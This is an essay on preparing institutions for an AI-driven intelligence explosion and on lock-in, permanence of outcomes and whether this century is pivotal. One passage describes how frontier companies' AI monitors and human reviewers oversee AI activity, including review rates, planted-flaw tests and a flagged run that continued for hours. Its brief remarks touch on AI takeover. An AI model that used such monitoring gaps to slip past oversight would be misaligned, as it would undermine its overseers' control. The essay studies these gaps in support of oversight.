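In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything invented and discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

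A fast transition would be difficult because technology would speed up more than human thought. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second way to picture the transition, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have the same decisions to make and a tenth of the time to understand them.

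In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think a century of progress in under a decade is likely once AI can do research as well as people. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimated that the total work AI systems could do was growing more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, an AI workforce that did 1% as much research as humans would match them in about a year and a half and do about twenty times as much a year later.

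However, progress doesn't grow in proportion to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development or particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because people would still have to run experiments, arrange supplies of special materials and comply with regulations. If so, some threats would develop more slowly, though hacking would not, and the response to those threats would be slower too.

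### Which problems can wait for better advice?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important problems of such a period "grand challenges". A development qualifies if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between painless extinction and the best possible civilisation. Nobody can measure that, so they chose their list by judgement. Besides the routes to catastrophe already described, it includes the moral and legal status of AI systems, ownership of resources in space, AI's effect on how people work out what is true, and how to share sudden wealth. It also allows for problems nobody has thought of yet.

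Some of these issues could quickly become practical, even if they sound remote now. For example, if a country granted AI systems political rights and gave every running copy a vote, the system that copied itself fastest could win the next election.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the all-or-nothing view of alignment, but they agree that some problems can wait for aligned AI to solve them. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But they would start work now if any of the following is true:

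1. The problem will arrive before AI that can help with it.
2. The opportunity to act will close before that AI exists.
3. Early work would change how soon the help comes, how good it is or who receives it.

A coup meets the first condition, because someone could seize power with AI much weaker than superintelligence and would then also control the superintelligence. Space law meets the second condition. The main treaty has hardly changed in nearly sixty years, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027. The third condition covers dull but useful work, such as changing the rules that stop civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models.

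MacAskill and Moorhouse's most interesting example of a closing opportunity is a deal to share power. While nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China could each do better by promising to share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. The argument depends on a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources being worth more than a 20% chance of having them all. That is true if each extra share matters less than the last, as it does for most people with money, but the two are worth the same if twice the resources are always twice as good. A leader who cares mainly about being ahead of rivals might still prefer to gamble. The winner might also break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard.

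The test also requires people to know roughly what order things will happen in. Someone who expects useful AI advisers two years before dangerous biological tools will leave more to the advisers than someone who expects the reverse. Acting early can also do damage, since a space treaty that lasts sixty years is a success only if its drafters understood the problem.

### Five conditions

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, propose three priorities for governments: finding out how far AI research is automated, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. Normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun, so governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in. In practice, a society would need to meet at least five conditions.

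Outsiders would need to be able to see what is happening inside the laboratories. This is hard because companies use their best systems internally before the public hears of them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies publish figures on automated research voluntarily and irregularly, and that each uses its own measures. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. The reviewed records make up at most about one in a million of all those on the platform concerned.

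Most of the activity is harmless, so the tiny share matters less than the number of serious problems that slip through. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws, such as a hidden weakness in code, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already tests its staff this way, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long people take to deal with a flagged problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an AI system's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. A company would surely bring in more reviewers in an emergency, but nobody knows whether that would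 be enough.

Chan and colleagues suggest going further and placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations.

Institutions can act faster when they have agreed beforehand what they will do, and when. In 2001 the European Union adopted a directive that allowed it to give temporary protection to large numbers of refugees at once. The directive went unused until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when ministers activated it in eight days. They still had to make a political decision, but they didn't have to design the policy first.

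For AI, the difficulty is choosing what should trigger a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the moment when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without a set trigger, each advance might seem too small to justify a response. But people would argue over what counts as half the work, just as METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether a speed-up was "less than two" or "roughly two".

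A trigger based on harm is easier to recognise but more likely to come too late. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that would let the government ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk, but if AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is today, it would make what is now a month's progress in that time.

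Powers that can be used quickly are also easier to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite. The draft bill guards against this by involving a judge and barring other agencies from suspending a model, though these safeguards slow the response somewhat.

**Defences would have to be ready before the threats.** Somebody would have to pay for protection against engineered viruses while the danger still looked hypothetical. Governments find this hard even for familiar dangers. The United States handed out most of its emergency stock of protective masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them, so hospitals ran short in 2020. The order in which AI abilities arrive could make preparation harder, for instance if models that could help design a virus came out before anyone had developed good safeguards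 against misuse.

**Institutions would need checks on power that still work when AI does the jobs of officials and soldiers.** Courts can punish a soldier who obeys a plainly illegal order, which gives soldiers a reason to refuse. The threat of punishment doesn't deter a machine, so its makers would have to build in a disposition to refuse. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law, publishing the rules that govern its behaviour, and giving citizens timely access to AI that can help them detect and challenge abuses.

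It is still unclear what "follow the law" would require of an AI system. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a system should do if it is instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. A system that refuses whenever it has a slight doubt is taking on the role of a judge, but a clever lawyer can persuade one that refuses only when certain to do almost anything. They want people to settle such cases before the systems are in use.

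Competition between states is another check, and fast growth could weaken it even if every economy grew in the same way. Suppose every economy follows the curve e^(t²), which rises faster than an exponential, and one country is one unit of time ahead of its rival. Its economy is then e^(2t+1) times as large as its rival's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. If both economies instead grew exponentially as e^t, the country with the same head start would stay about 2.7 times as large as its rival.

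Institutions would need to ensure that people whose labour nobody needs still have an income and political weight. Economic growth alone doesn't guarantee the income. If workers now receive 60% of a country's income, and AI triples the economy but cuts their share to 10%, total wages fall by half. Most of the gains go to the owners of capital and land, who are far fewer than wage earners.

A government could tax the gains and pay everyone a share, much as Alaska has done with its oil money since 1982. But in 2016 the state's governor cut the yearly payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap. People who live on such a payment depend on politicians to keep it going, and if they had no work to withhold, they would have fewer ways to resist a cut. Funding the payments is therefore probably easier than protecting them. Protecting them would require rules that a government could not easily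 change once it no longer relied on its citizens' work.

### How much of this is law?

As the table below shows, little of what the three priorities call for was law at the end of November 2026. The main American proposal is the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors introduced it in July to require independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing risk, with the strictest duties for the largest developers. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists many of the competing bills.

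| Priority | Already law | Proposed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| See how far AI research is automated | Safety reporting rules in California, New York and the EU, which either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to measure | Audits and incident reports under the FRONTIER Act |
| Steer and constrain an explosion | EU power to restrict or withdraw models sold in Europe | Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act; shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act |
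| Adapt to the effects | General laws on public health, elections and welfare, which nobody wrote with an intelligence explosion in mind | A fund for retraining workers; a commission on the future economy |

The European power mainly covers models on the market, so it may do little about a system that a company uses only for its own research. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say that one of the FRONTIER Act's authors was reworking it to require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. That would address the biggest gap in the first row, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. The retraining fund would help people move from one job to another, but it would help much less if AI could do the new job too.

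Governments sometimes act without a special law. CNA reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The government can therefore move quickly against a company, but the limits and triggers of this power are unclear, so nobody can plan around it.

Reporting rules also need someone who can understand the reports. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US Commerce Department, to set the standard for disclosure. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its safety findings. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked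 the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money.

### Restraint and power in big history

The idea that institutions must keep up with technology is older than the present debate. Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian psychologist and historian, argued in his law of techno-humanitarian balance that a society needs stronger cultural restraints to survive as its tools and weapons become more powerful. He treated a society's internal stability as the ratio of the quality of its restraints to its technological power. If power grows and restraint doesn't, the society becomes less stable and may destroy itself or its surroundings.

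Nazaretyan drew much of his evidence from crises in the distant past. He argued that Late Stone Age hunters became so well armed that they wiped out many of the large animals they lived on. Their numbers then fell, and the survivors' descendants turned to farming, which required larger groups to live together without constant killing. He also argued that violence has killed a shrinking share of the population over the millennia even though weapons have become far deadlier, so societies must have become better at restraining themselves.

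The law is hard to test because one can always attribute a society's collapse to too little restraint and its survival to enough. Avoiding this circularity would require measuring restraint before the outcome is known, and Nazaretyan had no agreed way to do that. Archaeologists also disagree about how violent prehistoric life was and why the large animals died out. Even if violence has declined as he thought, one nuclear war could reverse the trend in a day.

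In 2005 the physicist Alexander Panov listed about twenty turning points, from the origin of life some four billion years ago to the spread of computers, and found that each gap was roughly 2.7 times shorter than the one before. If this pattern continued, infinitely many turning points would crowd together before a certain date, as in Solomonoff's example. Panov's fit put that date at 2004, give or take 15 years. Nazaretyan, who also drew on other people's calculations, spoke of the middle of the century. He expected history to branch then, towards self-destruction, a long stagnation or a new kind of civilisation. In 2018 the historian Andrey Korotayev refitted Panov's list and got 2027, which he took to be when acceleration would give way to a slowdown.

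These dates are weak evidence. The result depends on which events count as turning points, and people know far more about recent centuries than about the distant past, so almost any list will look crowded near the time of writing. The pattern would also require extraordinarily fast change. After a gap of thirty years, the next gaps would last about eleven years, four years and nineteen months, each ending in a change comparable to the start of farming. Nazaretyan's simpler point, that dangerous tools call for better restraints, is sensible even without a date, but it leaves open how much restraint is enough.

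### Could AI speed up the institutions too?

AI might help restraint catch up. It could draft laws, find loopholes, forecast the effects of a policy and answer thousands of objections at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. They also imagine AI diplomats that could learn both sides' secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except the terms. Governments would first have to trust these diplomats, which again raises the problem of alignment.

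Chan and colleagues accept that AI could also speed up safety research and adaptation to new risks. They note that it may surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does so generally, which would give society longer to respond. If AI advisers became reliable early enough, a fast transition might be less dangerous than the comparison with 1925 suggests, because nobody in 1925 had such advisers.

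But much of the time institutions take isn't spent thinking, and some of it gives people a chance to object, organise or comply. The US drugs regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory committee meetings, and it held the one on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Suppose AI had done three-fifths of the work on the EU's AI Act instantly, and the rest, such as bargaining between governments and giving companies time to prepare, had taken as long as before. The process would have lasted about two years instead of five. At ten times today's pace, about twenty years' worth of progress would still happen in that time.

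The branches of government would not speed up equally either. A president or prime minister can order officials to use AI tomorrow, but hundreds of legislators have to persuade one another, and a court can't hear a case until someone brings it. If the executive became ten times faster and the bodies that check it only twice as fast, it could act and present the result as settled before anyone could stop it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest buying AI tools specifically to strengthen the checks between branches.

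## Would the outcome be permanent?

A president who acts before the courts can respond can present a result as settled, but most settled results in politics are eventually reversed. Ten years of misrule that people later corrected would not decide what civilisation becomes, so the threshold claim depends on its third premise, that the outcome would be permanent. Some of the possible disasters fit this premise much better than others.

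### Extinction and collapse

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. His comparison assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually rebuild.

There are good reasons to think people would at least survive. Catastrophes leave some regions almost untouched. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports the researcher's estimate that as few as 300 survivors could restore the population. At a growth rate of 1% a year, 300 people would become a million in about 800 years.

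Rebuilding industry is less certain. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, concluded that survivors could do it, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. They would have less access to resources and would need to relearn many skills, but unlike people in 1700, they would know that such technology is possible. Rodriguez worried most about extreme climate change, which could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and for hundreds of thousands of years. The paper is now labelled "outdated research". Ladish (2020) was more hopeful and expected full recovery within a few decades to a couple of centuries, provided that some states kept working.

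Recovery would also return people to the dangers that caused the collapse. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* therefore treats recovery as a stage that a civilisation may pass through more than once before it reaches safety. Suppose an industrial civilisation has an even chance of collapsing before it reaches safety, and survivors rebuild after nine in ten collapses. It then has a 91% chance of eventually reaching safety, or 82% if it has just collapsed. If the chance of collapse were 90% each time, these figures would be 53% and 47%. In both cases, a collapse reduces the chance of reaching safety much less than extinction would, so it fits the threshold claim poorly unless recovery is unlikely.

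In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that human extinction might not leave our part of space permanently empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he gives aliens about an even chance of eventually settling the region. Together, these guesses imply roughly a one-in-four chance that it stays empty. Extinction would still be permanent for humanity, but its effect on the region would mostly be to change who lives there. So anyone who calls it a loss for the universe has to believe that the replacements would be worse or might never come.

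### How a regime could outlast its founders

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to reverse. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, admitted in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no thorough technical report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman provided such a report in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that a dominant power with AGI could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

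The institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution leaves room for argument because nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they meant. Founders could instead spend years explaining their aims to an AI system and store the whole system, so that later officials could start a fresh copy and ask it what the founders intended. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

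Stored data can decay, but copies can correct one another. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Each additional pair of copies lowers the error rate further, as long as the errors are independent. An earthquake could damage every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost.

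The institution would also need servants to carry out its goals. Human soldiers and officials want other things as well, grow old and sometimes change sides. AI systems that shared the institution's goals would do none of this. Building such systems requires solving alignment, but Finnveden and colleagues think that solving a fairly easy version of the problem would be enough. The systems need only be about as capable as people, and an institution without rivals could run slow and expensive checks that a company in a race would skip.

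The AI systems serving the institution would also have to keep their goals as they learned about a changing world. The institution could often reset them to a thoroughly tested version. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and let them vote. If even that seemed risky, it could forbid the study of troublesome ideas or halt technological progress.

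Finally, the institution would have to survive attacks and accidents. If it had overwhelming military and economic power, it could use AI to watch anyone who might build a weapon or a rival state. Ord has put the risk that a natural disaster ends civilisation for good at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity a 37% chance of lasting a million years if nothing else went wrong. An AI civilisation should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power.

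Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but they are less certain of the argument about drifting goals. They give at least a 20% chance that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They are much more confident that one could be stable for millions of years on Earth, since a society that accepted complete stagnation could last that long.

### More ways to make power last

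MacAskill's essay for Forethought extends the argument to cases without a single all-powerful institution. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or by having AI imitate them. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also choose the values of the next generation, since most new minds would probably be designed AI systems, and a dictator whose population was designed to be loyal would hardly need secret police. People might also edit their own minds, for example to make their faith in a religion or a party unshakeable.

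Settling space could also make the distribution of power permanent. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims it first may keep it forever. *How to make the future better*, another essay in the same series, points out that a country or company with a temporary lead could seize unclaimed resources within the solar system. Capturing the sun's output would provide about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough to outgrow every rival without going to war.

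MacAskill thinks expansion into space could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because launching small craft towards every star in the galaxy would take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours. But the sun emits more energy in one minute than humanity would use in 30 million years at its present rate. Industry would therefore have to grow enormously before settlement on this scale was possible, and people could still change the rules during that growth.

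His most important idea for the threshold claim is "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure itself for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Its first steps could then be decisive even if nobody yet had the technology for permanent rule. The group that controlled the first superintelligence would be well placed to take those steps, because a small early lead could grow into dominance.

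Whether a government can rule forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in each stage. After ten stages, or about 10,000 years, the government has only a 35% chance of still ruling, and it is certain to fall eventually. If the risk instead halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government has about an 81% chance of ruling forever. A regime that has been entrenched for a decade therefore has a chance of lasting forever only if each new period is much safer than the last.

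### What brought earlier regimes down

Rulers have often claimed that their order would last, but Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues argue, in response to such examples, that past regimes fell for particular reasons, many of which AI could remove. The table lists the main causes of collapse they identify, plus economic failure.

| Cause of fall | Example | What AI could change | What would remain |
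|---|---|---|---|
| Death of leaders | Changes of course after Stalin and Mao died | Leaders could live longer or leave AI systems that never age | Leaders can change their minds |
| Revolt or coup | Soviet troops refused to support the coup of 1991 | Loyal machines could replace soldiers and police | Hackers, or a hidden flaw in the machines |
| Invasion | Spanish conquistadors and their local allies ended the Aztec empire | A world government would have no foreign enemy on Earth | Rival powers, if dominance is incomplete |
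| Economic failure | Shortages weakened the Soviet Union in the 1980s | AI could create great wealth and keep order without buying people's loyalty | Planning mistakes that nobody is free to point out |
| New ideas and inventions | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A regime could censor ideas or stop research | Discoveries by the regime's own AI systems |

Removing only one cause of political change would do little to make a regime permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan considers leadership succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, because something else would soon end the regime.

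If each of the five causes had a 2% chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime would last about ten years on average. Without one of them it would last about twelve and a half years, and with only one left it would last about fifty. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the combined risk below one in a million a year. History is weak evidence against lock-in, because no past regime could remove so many causes at once, but no past regime has come close to a risk that low either.

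### Drift, rivals and surprises

Having copies of an AI system check one another protects a regime best against random errors. The copies could share a blind spot, in which case they would all vote for the same mistake. Briefing them differently would expose some of these shared flaws, but probably not those that came from the original training. Finnveden and colleagues also worry about computer security. If the world had one centre of power, a single hack could do damage worldwide, whereas a divided world might contain it.

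Competition makes drift harder to prevent. A regime that stops research to protect its values will fall behind a rival that continues, so only a regime without serious rivals can safely stop. MacAskill thinks several powers could still lock in an arrangement if defence became permanently easier than attack, or if rivals built AI systems to enforce a treaty between them. But earlier defences such as castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody invented a way past them. The treaty would require each side to verify what the other's military AI was designed to do, which means understanding its inner workings far better than anyone does today.

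Unforeseen technology is a danger to any regime until there is nothing important left to invent, a condition called technological maturity. Nobody knows how far away that is. An intelligence explosion might bring it closer, but inventions would then come fastest just as a new regime was trying to secure itself. MacAskill replies that rulers would have strong reasons to tighten their control during such an upheaval, if only to keep dangerous weapons out of other people's hands. They would certainly try, but rulers have often failed to hold power during revolutions.

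*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about whether lock-in is possible rather than how likely it is, and it says that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they could never change. It also argues that some lock-in will happen eventually, because if there is a fixed yearly chance of entering a state that nobody can leave, society will enter one sooner or later. At 1% a year, the chance within a century is 63%. At 0.01% a year, it is only 1% within a century, though nearly certain over 100,000 years. The argument therefore gives little support to the threshold claim, which is about the near future.

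MacAskill's own estimate is more modest. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. That would make this century enormously important, but about two-thirds of the variance would remain at the end of it.

### When a good outcome sets too early

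Decent people could lock in bad laws too, although people who fear lock-in usually think of tyrants. The founders of the United States protected many freedoms but also required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. If they had been able to enforce every clause with AI that never aged, that requirement might have lasted as long as the freedoms. Our own laws probably contain mistakes that would be just as obvious to our descendants.

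Moral change may also depend on new generations replacing old ones. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances partly because old scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If something similar is true of morality, parents who could choose their children's values might end moral progress while meaning only to raise good people. The resulting world would have no dissidents, because everyone would want the world they had. *What is lock-in?* describes a category of Ord's that fits this case, the "desired dystopia", a world that people want although it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

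MacAskill notes that refusing to lock anything in can look reckless. A democrat who could rule out a future fascist takeover would have a strong reason to do so, and a fascist could reason the same way about democracy. Each may be right that the other will lock in their own system if given the chance. So if an outcome could be permanent, people are under pressure to settle questions before anyone has thought about them properly.

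Finnveden and colleagues suggest making a society stable against everything except chosen sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. That is better than fixing the answers to moral and political questions, but somebody must still decide who may vote, whether that includes AI systems, and what counts as reflection rather than manipulation. Those decisions would be as hard to undo as any others.

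### Would survival be enough?

If good outcomes can fall permanently short, avoiding disaster may secure only part of what is at stake. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates this with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even raising their quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing the risk completely.

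The 10% figure sounds very pessimistic for a world that has avoided disaster. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which the value of a future is the product of many factors, so one bad mistake can spoil the rest. If humanity got each of ten factors 80% right, the result would be worth about 11% of the best possible future. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare reaching such a future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is harder if the island is small and the crew aren't looking for it.

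This depends on how one measures value. If twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good, a happy world confined to one planet is worth almost nothing compared with a happy galaxy. But if a peaceful, healthy and free society already achieves most of what matters, many futures would count as very good, and survival would secure much more than 10% of the best possible value. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse grants that the percentages can mislead, since a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be vastly better than today's world, with real joy and discovery.

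In the same thread, a reader named Rafael accepts that the best futures are a narrow target. But since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to miss it, he argues that it makes more sense to look for much better conditions that are easy to reach and hard to lose. Moorhouse agrees that it could be wrong to gamble everything on a slim chance of perfection, for example by handing all power to somebody who might use it well. He hopes the two approaches recommend similar actions in practice, since both would avoid concentrating power. Rafael replies that they may sometimes conflict, for example when the nearest improvement leads away from the best future.

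Survival and quality are also hard to separate cleanly. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment by AI as a failure to survive, but he notes that AI systems would probably carry on a civilisation of their own after a takeover, so the harm lies in what kind of civilisation it is. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar point in *Discussion Thread*, from a March 2025 debate that preceded the series, and added that much of the work people do affects both. If takeover counts as a loss of quality instead, the 36-fold gap partly reflects how the two categories are defined. The illustration also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one with vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Moorhouse says the series omitted them to keep its argument focused and that they deserve attention.

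MacAskill regards tractability, or how much difference effort can make, as the weakest part of his case. A problem 36 times as large deserves no more effort if each hour of work solves a thirty-sixth as large a share of it. People broadly agree on what it would mean to prevent a pandemic, but they disagree about what would make the distant future better, and nobody will be able to check the results for a very long time. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

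He also warns against committing to any particular vision of the ideal society. He would instead aim for "viatopia", a society in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open. But to stay open, such a society would have to stop any group within it from closing off everyone else's options, so it would need a few very durable rules from the start.

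## Is this the decisive period of history?

Some decision may one day settle civilisation's course for good, but people alive today may not be the ones who make it. The threshold claim therefore depends on its fourth premise, that the decisive period is near. Forecasts that AI will take over AI research within a few years suggest that the transition may come soon, but they don't show that nothing later will matter as much.

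### From the time of perils to the most important century

Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that if the observable universe contains no other intelligent life, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe.

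Parfit mostly asserted without defending the idea that this is the decisive period of history. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) found only one argument for it, in Parfit's 2015 talk. Parfit argued that a single disaster can wipe out a species that lives on one planet, so the danger should fall once people have spread to others.

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a similar transition on many worlds, where a species discovers science and soon gains the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do and survive the "time of perils", while others perish. The phrase now refers to a two-part hypothesis. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* states that hypothesis as the claim that the risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

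Ord put numbers on this idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He dated the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic explosion, in 1945, and estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. He attributed nearly two-thirds of that risk to misaligned AI. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a talk he gave shortly before the book came out, he argued that the period must be short because humanity will either reduce the risk or be destroyed by it. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and less than a 3% chance of surviving twenty.

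In 2021 Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved the emphasis from survival to AI. In his blog series "The Most Important Century", he argued that AI able to automate scientific research could bring a strange, seemingly distant future within decades, and that people's choices this century might shape a civilisation spread across the galaxy. He estimated that there was about a two-thirds chance of such AI being developed by 2100.

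### The most danger or the most influence?

A period can be riskier than any other without giving anyone much influence. MacAskill writes that if a catastrophe were likely but nobody could do anything about it, the danger would interest historians but would not affect what anyone ought to do.

MacAskill defines how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources then rather than investing it. Influence in this sense depends partly on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, with no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Influence also depends on how many people there are. In a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill notes that more may have been at stake in the 20th century than in the 17th, but that one person might have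 had more influence in the 17th, when there were a fifth as many people.

The threshold claim requires both danger and influence. It also implies something close to the hinge claim, because if the transition settles what civilisation becomes, no later period can settle it again. MacAskill argues that anyone who can't believe we live at the most influential time ever must therefore reject the story in which the first superintelligence determines everything that follows.

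### MacAskill's long odds

MacAskill thinks that before looking at any evidence, we should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, with the same number of people in each century, ours would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential.

Evidence can raise that chance, but it has to be very strong. A probability of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999, and a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Moving from the first to the second would take evidence about 1,100 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill estimates this factor at about 3 for a randomised trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

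MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about the future can be that strong, because people in many periods would have found similar arguments convincing. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si told the king of Qin that his chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king unified China, but his dynasty fell about fifteen years later. Suppose people in one of the past hundred centuries would have seen equally good signs that they were living at the hinge. Then the signs we see are at most 100 times more likely if we are living at the hinge than if we aren't, which raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to at most about 1%. In 2019 MacAskill put the probability between 0.1% and 1%, though he admitted that the range felt "very made-up".

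MacAskill objected that the arguments rested on neither data nor trends. This is now partly out of date, because researchers have measured how fast AI research is speeding up. But those measurements bear only on whether the transition is near, so the claim that it will decide everything afterwards still rests on argument.

### What should the starting odds be?

Ord rejected the assumption that every century is equally likely to be the most influential, in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He pointed out that some decisive events can happen only once. A species can't die out twice, and a complete lock-in leaves later generations nothing to decide. If each century has a 1% chance of being decisive when no earlier century was, the first has a 1% chance overall but the hundredth has only a 0.37% chance, because the event may well have happened before then.

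Nobody knows the true chance that a given century is decisive, so Ord used a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event hasn't happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n+2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord then argued for counting lives instead of years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule that he prefers.

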